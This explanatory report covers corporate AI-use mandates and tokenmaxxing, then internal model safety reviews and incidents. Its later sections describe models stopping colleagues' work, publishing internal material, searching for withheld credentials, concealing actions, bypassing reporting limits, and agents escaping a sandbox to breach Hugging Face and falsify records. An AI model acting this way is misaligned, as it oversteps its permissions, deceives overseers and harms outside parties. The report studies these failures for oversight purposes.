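Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes chips and also trains models, told staff in November 2025 that he wanted AI to automate every task it could. According to Business Insider, he asked whether managers who were telling people to use less AI were "insane". On a podcast in March 2026, he said he would be deeply alarmed if an engineer earning $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of tokens a year. Nvidia sells the chips that produce those tokens, so Huang has an interest in setting the number high. His remarks are not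 a published staff rule. No usage rule at xAI has become public, though the company may have one that hasn't leaked.

Some of the bluntest demands come from China. Luo Fuli, who leads work on large models at Xiaomi, said publicly that team members who had fewer than 100 AI conversations a day could resign. That is about one every five minutes in an eight-hour day. Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026) reports the remark and the controversy it caused, and also reports that Alibaba had put AI metrics into staff goals or reviews. DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace app, reportedly forbade its employees to write documents or take notes by hand.

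### Which tools do the rules favour?

A company can require its staff to use AI without giving them an unreleased model, and most of these rules concerned tools that customers could also buy. The companies usually preferred their own tools, but some didn't stick to that preference.

Amazon told engineers in November 2025 that it did not plan to support any more coding tools from other companies, though it continued to support those already in use. It wanted engineers to use Kiro, its own coding tool, which had been on public sale since July. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) quotes the company as telling staff that it used their feedback to improve its products.

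Amazon's developers objected, partly because the company limited their use of Claude Code while its cloud business sold customers access to it. Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi* reports that Amazon gave way in May 2026, when it opened Claude Code to staff and promised Codex a week later, with both running on Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock.

Microsoft moved in the opposite direction. In 2025, Liuson had asked managers to count competitors' tools as well as Microsoft's own. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Code then became so popular with engineers that Microsoft began cancelling licences for it in May 2026. Engineers had until 30 June to switch to the command-line version of Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. In August, however, the company made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 the default model for internal use. A rule that favours an in-house tool may therefore still require employees to use another developer's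 model.

Google required engineers to get approval before coding with outside tools, according to SightsIn Plus. One reason was to protect confidential information, and People Matters mentions a version of Gemini trained on company documents. However, TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that some Google DeepMind teams were allowed to use Claude Code. In April 2026, after a critic called Google's engineers mediocre and far behind, someone replying on the company's behalf said that more than 40,000 of them used coding agents every week, and that staff had their own versions of Google's tools and "custom models" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Outsiders can't use those models, but they could be public models with extra training on Google's code.

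Meta encouraged employees to use Hatch, its agent that can browse the web and operate other applications, but did not require them to. Employees had been testing Hatch for several weeks by September 2026, ahead of an expected public release. Meta also gave staff its own models along with tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to a report by The Information that Parekh quotes in *AI*.

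### What happens when usage becomes a target?

Suppose one engineer uses 10 million tokens in a month to finish ten useful changes, and a colleague uses 2 million to finish four. Ranking them by token use gives the same order as ranking them by useful changes. Their manager then announces that token use will count in the next review. The colleague leaves an agent running overnight on summaries that nobody will read, which uses another 20 million tokens. The colleague now ranks first with 22 million, and the two engineers' combined use has risen from 12 million to 32 million, but neither has finished any more changes.

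Gergely Orosz reported in *The Pulse* that developers at Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and other large companies were deliberately wasting tokens to improve their usage figures. Staff call the practice "tokenmaxxing". It is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to target it.

Meta's leaderboard, called "Claudeonomics" after Anthropic's model, is the best-known case. It awarded titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". The Next Web said Meta had introduced it, but Munis (2026) reports that an employee built it independently. Meta never made a place on the leaderboard a formal goal, but staff had good reason to treat it as one because the company was also reviewing them on AI-driven impact.

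Meta's leaderboard covered more than 85,000 employees and recorded over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user accounted for about 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average. At $5 per million tokens, that would cost about $1.4 million, according to Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), though Meta hasn't published what it paid. Huang's minimum of $250,000 a year would buy 50 billion tokens at the same price, and Meta's top user used more than five times that in 30 days. Neither Mark Zuckerberg nor Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, was in the top 250.

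A large total may reflect productive work. A few weeks earlier, Bosworth had described an engineer who spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and produced five to ten times as much. He said such people should carry on with no limit. But the leaderboard recorded only tokens, so nobody could use it to tell that engineer from someone whose agent was repeating useless work. The employee who built the leaderboard took it down in April, after details leaked.

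Amazon had a similar problem with KiroRank, an unofficial leaderboard. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes reports that employees ran agents on meaningless tasks to raise their rank. Amazon shut the leaderboard down in May 2026 because of concern about computing costs.

Counting AI-written code instead of tokens also distorts behavior. Huxiu describes an internet company in Shenzhen that tracked the AI-generated share of each programmer's code. Programmers there posted screenshots to argue that the system had misclassified their AI-generated code as handwritten. Other employees had to pass off handwritten plans as AI output to get them approved.

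Usage targets also make the adoption figures that AI developers publish weaker evidence that employees find the tools useful. Anthropic's engineers took up Claude Code quickly without any known target. But if 80 percent of Amazon's software developers use AI every week when the company's target is 80 percent, that mostly shows they are responding to the target.

### From usage targets to spending limits

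Cost was probably the main reason companies changed course. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) described a general move towards spending caps as early as June 2026. Uber, which buys AI tools but doesn't develop frontier models, had ranked teams by their AI use and then used up its annual budget for AI coding tools in four months.

Meta also faced limits from outside. In June the Financial Times reported that Google was throttling Meta's supply of tokens, according to Gizmodo. Meta tells its staff to use more AI but buys some of it from Google, a competitor, so their use depends partly on how much Google can sell. BestHub quotes an internal Meta warning that AI spending was on course to reach tens of billions of dollars. It also describes a dashboard for setting budgets and enforcing limits for roughly 6,000 employees, and a push to replace Claude with Meta's own coding assistant, MetaCode.

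In September, two Meta executives, Maher Saba and Santosh Janardhan, told engineers that the company would not use adoption dashboards or token counts to judge their impact. New review guidance replaced references to "usage of AI" with a statement that results "can be supported by AI or other means". By then agents were helping with 93 percent of Meta's code changes, so Meta had little to lose by dropping a measure of AI use that could hardly distinguish one engineer from another.

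Microsoft set a budget target for each division's spending on AI tokens from July 2026, and employees could track their own spending. 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* first reported this, and TechRadar's *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* gives the details. Many engineers were spending between hundreds and a few thousand dollars a month. An engineer spending $3,000 a month would spend $36,000 a year, about a seventh of what Huang expects a well-paid engineer to spend.

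Jay Parikh, a Microsoft executive vice president, wrote to staff that the company wanted "more impact per token", not fewer tokens. Microsoft declined to comment on the report when contacted by ITPro for *Microsoft has joined the growing list of companies cracking down on ‘tokenmaxxing’*. A budget controls waste better than a leaderboard does, but it doesn't measure impact either. An engineer near the limit might choose a weaker model for a difficult job, or not attempt the job.

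Amazon's revision, on 27 October 2026, was the most candid. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) called token counts, adoption rates and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters. It described discovering that AI did not help with a piece of work as "a finding, not a failing", and said engineers in that position should document why and tell their manager.

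Terkowitz nevertheless defended keeping the figures, because Amazon had found that they correlated well with useful output. That correlation is plausible, but it doesn't show that making people use more tokens makes them more productive, since a busy, capable engineer probably uses more of every tool. Terkowitz also encouraged managers to look at the lowest and highest tenth of AI users on their teams, to learn why the lowest used so little and whether the highest were producing more.

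Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, points out that an engineer who honestly reports that AI doesn't help will probably also be in the lowest tenth, and has to trust the manager to tell a reasoned objection from reluctance. Terkowitz still told engineers who hadn't taken up AI to do so "as soon as possible". By the end of 2026, then, Amazon was still monitoring usage but no longer treated it as a goal.

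### What do employees object to?

Job loss and surveillance are the most serious complaints, and Meta employees faced both at once. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reported that Meta was increasing its monitoring of employees' work, apparently to collect training data, as it confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. The monitoring recorded keystrokes and other activity on work devices. Meta has since paused it, but sources told WIRED that it had eroded many employees' trust in the company's AI tools. Some were reluctant to connect Hatch to their personal email or calendar.

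Twenty-six current and former employees sued Meta over the layoffs on 13 July 2026. They allege that it unlawfully targeted people who had taken leave, according to the law firm Holland & Hart's *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*. Their complaint also alleges that Meta ranked staff using several systems, including token dashboards and keystroke data. It describes labels for each employee's stage of AI adoption, such as "AI Native" and "AI Enabled", in passages quoted in *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans*.

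The plaintiffs say that Meta's scores penalised them for taking leave. An employee who is away for three months of a six-month period will record about half the usage of a colleague who uses AI tools at the same rate, unless the company adjusts for the absence. Meta denies the allegations, and a spokesperson told WIRED that it never used the labels to evaluate performance. The case was still in progress in September, so it does not yet show that anyone lost a job because of their token count. But it does show why usage figures that seem harmless on a leaderboard could harm employees if a company used them to decide layoffs.

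Fear of replacement can also make the tools worse. One employee quoted by Huxiu left an AI system's mistakes uncorrected so that it wouldn't learn the job. A company can't rely on feedback from staff testing if some of the testers think good feedback will put them out of work.

Other complaints concern the quality of the work and the effect on the people doing it. Amazon employees told the Financial Times that they doubted AI was useful for most of their work because of the risk of errors. More than 1,000 of the company's staff have signed Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *AI Open Letter*, which calls for a more responsible rollout. Some Chinese programmers now jokingly call themselves "chat engineers", reflecting the same worry about losing skills that Anthropic's engineers raised in interviews.

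Even willing users may dislike what their colleagues do with AI. Brockman wrote in August, in a post quoted by Willison, that many people at OpenAI connect ChatGPT to Slack, the company's messaging system. He said staff strongly disliked it when a coworker's ChatGPT asked them for help, although they would happily have done the same work for the coworker. Anyone measuring adoption by messages sent or tasks started would count these requests as a success.

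Research on mandates suggests that the resentment matters to employers too. A report co-authored by Stanford management researcher Arvind Karunakaran found that compulsory AI use may raise productivity at first. Over time, employees tend to feel devalued and look for ways to meet the requirement without thinking, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). This is consistent with what happened at Meta and Amazon, though neither company has published a comparison of teams with and without usage targets.

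### Has the pressure caused any faults?

Two public cases connect heavy AI use with failures, but neither shows that a mandate caused one. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Meta had called off another large round of layoffs. According to WIRED's summary of that report, Meta did so because of more software bugs linked to reliance on AI and slower progress on agents than it had expected. The summary does not identify particular bugs or link them to a tool employees were required to use. But if the report is right, Meta had found that its agents could not yet replace the people it was planning to lay off.

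The other case is an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system that customers use, and that the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual changes. It described the effect as very limited, involving one service for examining cloud costs in one region.

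Amazon's explanation is reasonable but incomplete. An agent without permission to delete the environment couldn't have deleted it, and a person was responsible for that permission. But Kiro decided to delete it, so the AI's role was more than incidental. The connection with Amazon's 80 percent target is weaker, because there is no public evidence that the engineers used Kiro to meet it. Amazon said it responded by adding safeguards, including mandatory peer review before anyone changes a live system.

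## What checks come before and during internal use?

Amazon's mandatory peer review checks work that an agent has already done. A frontier developer also has to decide, much earlier, whether to give its staff a new model at all. Anthropic has published the fullest account of such a decision, made in February 2026 about Mythos Preview. For other companies, the best evidence is their safety policies and their answers to a questionnaire.

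### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

Anthropic had put early checkpoints of previous models straight into its staff's coding agents, including Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the agent take many actions without asking the user. It added the 24-hour alignment review because Mythos Preview had improved so much during training, and it wanted to reduce the risk of a misaligned model acting against the company from inside its systems.

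Staff from the alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and security teams ran about a dozen quick sets of tests in parallel. Some looked for bad intentions. An automated auditor put the model through many simulated situations and looked for misbehaviour. Staff also ran this audit with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed, since a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. In its later, fuller assessment, Anthropic found signs in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests that Mythos Preview had privately considered whether it was being tested. Security specialists also tested whether the model would steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys.

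Other tests measured what the model could get away with if it did have bad intentions. The team checked how well it could evade safeguards and whether it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. They also measured how much it could work out without writing down any reasoning, because people can't read a plan the model hasn't written down.

In the remaining tests, the team gave Mythos Preview a week's worth of requests that staff had made to coding agents, and reviewed its recent behavior in training.

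The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Mythos Preview refused to steal weights or root keys even under pressure. In one case, it received malicious hidden instructions and told the user about them instead of following them.

Other results were less reassuring. The model was much better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It was also better at reasoning without writing it down, which made it more plausible that it could plan something without leaving a trace. It sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it hadn't, and on hard mathematics problems it sometimes submitted proofs it knew were wrong. Anthropic thought the model's competence made these faults harder to spot in transcripts, though still detectable, and it still opened the model to wider staff use.

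### Why did the review miss the worst behaviour?

Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only when staff used it. Anthropic later concluded that the review hadn't tested the model enough on long tasks, where the company had most expected trouble. The automated auditor could not easily simulate very long sessions convincingly, and a 24-hour deadline encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. Keeping the test group small also limited the variety of tasks the model was given.

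The worst behaviour was also rare, and a short test can easily miss rare events. Suppose one session in 10,000 ends in a serious unauthorised action, and testers run 2,000 sessions in a day. They have about an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one such action. If 1,000 employees each run ten sessions a day, the company should expect one such action a day. Small pilots with outside partners had the same weakness, and they produced no reports of serious alignment incidents.

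Another difficulty was that Mythos Preview behaved better than older models in most respects. All the versions Anthropic had used appeared less risky than Opus 4.6 on every assessment that separated the model's tendencies from its abilities. The added danger came from Mythos Preview's abilities and the harder tasks staff gave it. A review that only compares a new model's intentions with those of the last one can therefore be correct and still miss an increase in risk.

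Anthropic called the review a "coarse go/no-go check". It was reasonable evidence that the model wouldn't steal its own weights if asked to, but weak evidence about how it would behave across thousands of long coding sessions. The full assessment in the system card drew on many hundreds of hours of expert time, tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts, and staff use of the model. Because some of the evidence came from staff use, Anthropic couldn't have gathered all of it by delaying internal use.

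One way around this problem is to let a few employees do real work with the model before everyone else gets it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access. A small group still sees fewer rare failures than a whole company would, but it uses the model for real tasks while limiting the number of people running it.

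### Did later Claude models get the same review?

Anthropic still thought the review had been worthwhile and promised to repeat it for future models. It planned to rehearse the tests on an even earlier checkpoint so that technical faults wouldn't use up part of the 24 hours. It was also investing in more tests that run inside the agent tools staff use. Both changes address weaknesses Anthropic had found, but neither would make rare behaviour easy to catch in a day.

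By August 2026 the review had become a regular process with its own section in Anthropic's risk report, which focused on Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. This is good evidence that Anthropic kept its promise, but it doesn't show that every later model went through the same dozen sets of tests or had a full 24 hours.

The review is meant to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. Anthropic raised its estimate of that risk from "very low" to "low" in its August report. It kept the higher rating in its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain about the risk.

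The August report also gives a strong reason to check models before staff use them. Anthropic argues that, for the kinds of misalignment it considers most relevant to everyday use, its own use of its models is more likely to lead to a catastrophe than its customers' use. If so, a company that saves its most careful testing for the public launch is doing much of that testing too late.

### What did companies tell the Future of Life Institute?

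The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades developers on safety twice a year. It also sends them a survey with three questions about internal use. It asks about "broad" internal deployment, meaning that many teams can use a model for normal work, not just a few teams that are testing or developing it.

Five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai) returned the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (December 2025). Meta took part in the survey for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), and xAI did not. Not every company answered the questions on internal use. The table separates OpenAI's answers from the others.

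| Question | OpenAI, 2025 | Other answers, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 | Other answer, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did outside safety tests finish before broad staff use? | No, after it | One company: yes. One company: yes for scheming, situational awareness and hacking | No, after it | Yes |
| What testing does broad staff use require? | Extra safeguards during development at the "Critical" level | One company: no formal requirements. One company: the same effort as for release | Work under way on tests, safeguards and procedures | A formal process, less strict than for release |
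| Did the company report logging all staff use for at least 30 days? | Not stated | One company: yes | Not stated | Yes |

OpenAI's 2025 answer, "after", concerned GPT-5. It shows that staff were using the model widely before all the outside test results were in. It doesn't show that the model was untested, because the question covers only when tests by outsiders finished. OpenAI says eight outside groups tested GPT-5, and a company that commissions one small test can finish it before broad staff use much more easily than one that commissions eight.

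The institute nevertheless advised OpenAI in 2026 to evaluate the risks of internal use before broad use began. That is good advice, at least for tests of whether a model might sabotage work or evade control. If an outside group finds such a problem after thousands of employees have started using the model, the company can still fix it before the public launch, but it has already taken much of the risk.

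Testing requirements for internal use varied widely in the 2025 survey. One company had no formal risk management for internal use, while another required as much as it did for a public release. These answers don't show how good the tests were, and applying release requirements to internal use gives little protection if the release tests are weak.

In both surveys, one company reported keeping the inputs and outputs of all internal use for at least 30 days. Logs let investigators reconstruct what a model did, including actions the employee using it didn't notice, but 30 days may be too short if a problem takes months to discover. In both years, OpenAI answered the question about safeguards by referring to its previous answer, which didn't mention logging. It may well keep logs, but it didn't tell the institute for how long.

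The other company's 2026 answer listed more safeguards than any answer from the year before. It included filters against misuse, analysis of all internal interactions for abnormal activity, and live monitoring that can change suspicious outputs. This may reflect progress, but the respondents changed between the two surveys, so the table can't show an industry trend.

The companies' answers are unaudited, but few of the companies had published much else on the subject. In its 2025 report, the Future of Life Institute found no public plan from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta or xAI for controlling misaligned models inside the company. Google DeepMind had published what the institute called an early sketch of one, without technical details.

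### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out what the company must do as its models become more dangerous. It has two main levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

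Under that rule alone, staff could use a model just below "Critical" with no extra safeguards. But the policy also requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated "High" for cybersecurity, as the Future of Life Institute noted. OpenAI's examples include requiring a person to approve an agent's actions and keeping logs that nobody can edit. OpenAI left this requirement out of its 2025 survey answer, so the answer made its policy on internal use look weaker than it was.

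In 2026 OpenAI explained why a model's hacking ability matters inside the company. If a model tends to copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research but is bad at hacking, ordinary security will probably stop it. It might succeed once it is good enough at hacking and can also work alone for long periods. OpenAI told the institute that this made internal deployment "a meaningful surface to consider" and that it was speeding up work on tests, safeguards and procedures. Its answer the previous year had instead concentrated on a level that none of its models had reached.

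In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the policy before it had a model at the "Critical" level. The institute's 2026 index, which used evidence collected until early June, still listed the April 2025 version as the latest. OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity by 1 September, so if it updated the policy in time, it did so within about three months.

On 18 November, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test, OpenAI described its checks during research, internal deployment and external deployment in *Managing frontier AI risk*. For internal deployment, OpenAI says it tests the model's alignment and then watches its behaviour closely. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors all internal uses in which a model can operate tools.

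OpenAI has also tightened safeguards at the research stage, before most staff get a model. It trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if it detects that a model has got online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. It can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, but that doesn't include the time it takes to notice a problem and give the order.

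OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that some checks should come even earlier, with developers required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind required of aircraft makers and nuclear operators. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and offers only initial guidelines, so the paper is better evidence of what the company thinks developers should do than of what it already does.

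### Who decides?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's power to overrule the group.

There is a reasonable case for letting executives decide, since they are responsible for the whole company and an advisory group can be wrong. But executives also gain the most from having a stronger model sooner, and with internal use there may be no outsider who could notice a bad decision.

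Anthropic's research leaders had a similar conflict of interest when they reviewed the findings on Mythos Preview, because their teams were going to use the model, which proved very valuable to them. They also had reason to be careful, since a misaligned model would have been operating inside their systems. But Anthropic didn't say which results would have made them keep the model out of staff tools, so outsiders can't judge how hard the review was to pass.

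Anthropic lets more people look at its reasoning afterwards. Under its April 2026 policy, as the institute summarises it, risk reports must cover decisions to deploy models internally, and many employees can read them without redactions. An outside review is compulsory only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic concluded that month that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed it. The company's own judgement about a model can therefore determine whether the policy requires an outside review, although METR had already reviewed some of Anthropic's work.

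Less is public about the other companies. Google DeepMind extended its safety policy to large-scale internal deployment in September 2025, but the institute found it unclear who could stop a deployment without executives' agreement. Meta's April 2026 policy requires preliminary tests before "controlled deployments", which come before a release. If the tests show much more risk than earlier assessments did, Meta has to add protections before the controlled deployment. In its August 2025 policy, xAI lists internal AI use among the subjects it intends to publish information about or share with outside reviewers.

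In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot that lets outsiders examine more of its internal checks. Embedded evaluators from METR, Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire and the nonprofit research lab Transluce work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The evaluators could help with the problem in OpenAI's survey answers if they start work on a model before most OpenAI staff do. However, they only advise and report, and OpenAI still decides whether staff can use a model.

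### Who can use models without refusal training?

The 24-hour review mainly checked for harm the model might cause by itself. It offered little protection against an employee who wanted to misuse the model. Companies need limits on access to guard against such misuse, especially for "helpful-only" models, which are not trained to refuse dangerous requests.

Testers need helpful-only models because a refusal doesn't show whether a model could answer a question about, say, making a biological weapon. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in some of its tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, for its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), that it also tested helpful-only models, instead of giving models extra training in dangerous tasks to see how capable they could become.

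In the December 2025 survey, two companies other than OpenAI reported that they restricted helpful-only models to staff who applied with a legitimate research need, and that this access expired. An expiry date is a simple and useful rule because without one, the number of people with access will tend to grow as researchers change projects and nobody has much reason to remove their old permissions.

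OpenAI didn't tell the institute who on its staff could use helpful-only models, and the other company that answered in 2026 didn't select the option about restricting them. This doesn't show that either company lets all its employees use them. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI and two other companies reported giving outside evaluators access to helpful-only models or to base models, which haven't had the later training that teaches a model to refuse.

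A limit also works only if the company applies it to everyone it is meant to cover. Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to block help with biological weapons, and it first deployed models with this protection in May 2025. The Next Web reported that the filters did not run on Anthropic's contractors' chats, which numbered 133 million, until April 2026. For eleven months, contractors used Anthropic's models with weaker protection than the company intended. By the end of that period, investigators could not have checked the earliest chats using logs kept for only 30 days.

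### What can a company keep to itself?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a pass mark for letting staff use a new model. The two best-documented cases are a model that passed its review and a model that OpenAI withdrew after some staff had started using it. A company could have withheld a model from all its staff because of a bad result without telling the public, so outsiders can't work out how often these checks stop a model from being used.

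Outsiders also can't tell how many people have access to helpful-only models, how often companies refuse requests for access, or who reads the logs. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed list of people with access to a dangerous model would help a spy. But a company could publish the number of people with access, and the longest time that access lasts, without helping spies.

The most important gap is in telling outside authorities about models that turn out to be too dangerous to release. The institute asked companies whether they had a written policy of doing so, even for models they never planned to release. OpenAI had no such policy in either survey. Google DeepMind answered in 2026 that it "aims" to inform governments if a model poses a serious risk to public safety that the company hasn't dealt with. Anthropic made a firmer commitment in its 2025 answer, saying it would notify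 the US government when a model needed the company's stronger safeguards.

A company can be open even without a policy. OpenAI told the public that Astra might be "Critical" weeks before releasing it. But OpenAI was planning to release Astra, so customers would soon have discovered what it could do. A company has much less reason to make such an announcement about a model that only its staff will ever use.

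## What has gone wrong with models still inside the company?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed serious failures involving models the public couldn't use. Some happened while employees were using a model for their own work. Others happened during cybersecurity tests, when models broke into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

### Reckless actions during staff use

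A researcher at Anthropic asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the model stopped every similar evaluation, including colleagues'. Another employee wanted help preparing internal technical material, and the model published it on a public web page. Anthropic described both cases in the model's system card and reported "a few dozen" significant incidents in internal use.

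Early versions also searched for, and sometimes found, login credentials that staff had withheld from them. In rare cases the model tried to hide what it had done. It once came across the exact answer to an estimation question through a method its instructions prohibited, then reasoned that its final answer shouldn't look too accurate.

Anthropic's automated monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's responses, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 1 in 500,000. These rates are hard to interpret because Anthropic didn't say how many responses it monitored. The count of incidents is more useful. Staff had used the model for about 30 working days when Anthropic published the card, so a few dozen significant incidents amount to roughly one a day.

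Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means, and was not pursuing a hidden goal. That explanation fits the stopped evaluations well, but it fits the concealment less well, because Anthropic also found internal activity associated with deception while the model was hiding what it had done.

The company admitted that, even after the 24-hour review, it hadn't known how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them. Nearly all the incidents involved versions from before the company adjusted the model's training. Staff complained most often that the final version kept working on a task when it should have stopped and waited for a person, which was a milder form of the same fault.

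OpenAI temporarily withdrew its model for long-running tasks from staff because of similar incidents. In one case, according to IT Brief, the model found a way to speed up a training benchmark and had been told to report the result only in Slack. Under the benchmark's public rules, however, participants submit results on GitHub, so the model spent about an hour finding a way past its restrictions and posted the result there. Earlier models had given up when the restrictions stopped them.

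### How long did OpenAI take to notice the Hugging Face attack?

The Hugging Face incident happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym, not during staff use. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave messages for one another and get online. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

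About 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They took login credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

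OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The table follows the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | No wider response disclosed |
| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run |
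| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement, a day earlier, of a break-in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about activity in OpenAI's own research systems | Began stopping the tests and investigating |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials that Hugging Face also recognised | Told Hugging Face that the two cases were probably connected |

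Press accounts of the delay differ because they count from different events. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI didn't know about the breach for a week. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that staff failed to notice the agents' misbehaviour for weeks. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began and nearly eight weeks after one of its teams first saw an agent using a message board.

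The longer delay reveals more about how OpenAI was run. By 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, responders knew that agents were using an improvised message board. Yet OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage, who were deciding whether to restart the tests, didn't understand that the board existed or why it mattered.

The alert that exposed the agents came only after they had attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. By then, Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion on its own and, according to The Decoder, contacted the FBI.

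Nobody has fully established why the attack ended. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's security team with detecting and stopping it. But METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons it couldn't determine. If those runs ended because they finished or reached a limit, then the attack stopped partly by luck.

OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of most of its staff's coding agents, but it hadn't turned this monitoring on for these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation by looking for exactly the kinds of behaviour that had occurred.

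### What could the outside investigators see?

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate how the agents had behaved. They spent six days at its offices over three visits. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it.

OpenAI also set the scope, which ran from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators could therefore study how the agents worked together, but not why staff had let the June run continue. The account of what OpenAI's employees saw and did comes from OpenAI alone. It is believable because it embarrasses the company, but no outsider has checked whether the list of missed warnings is complete.

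OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report said so. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They wrote that this had affected their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their findings.

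The records were also incomplete. METR estimated that it had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, asked why OpenAI hadn't preserved the rest. METR attributes the gaps partly to test computers resetting. Agents had faked entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments, and METR couldn't rule out that they had later altered other records.

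Much less is available from before OpenAI rebuilt the affected service. METR saw only one transcript from that period, and OpenAI told it that the rebuild had erased the first message board. However, OpenAI's technical report says the company preserved the old service's storage, so some of those messages may still exist.

The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although some of the attacking agents had run on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that took them some time to find. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

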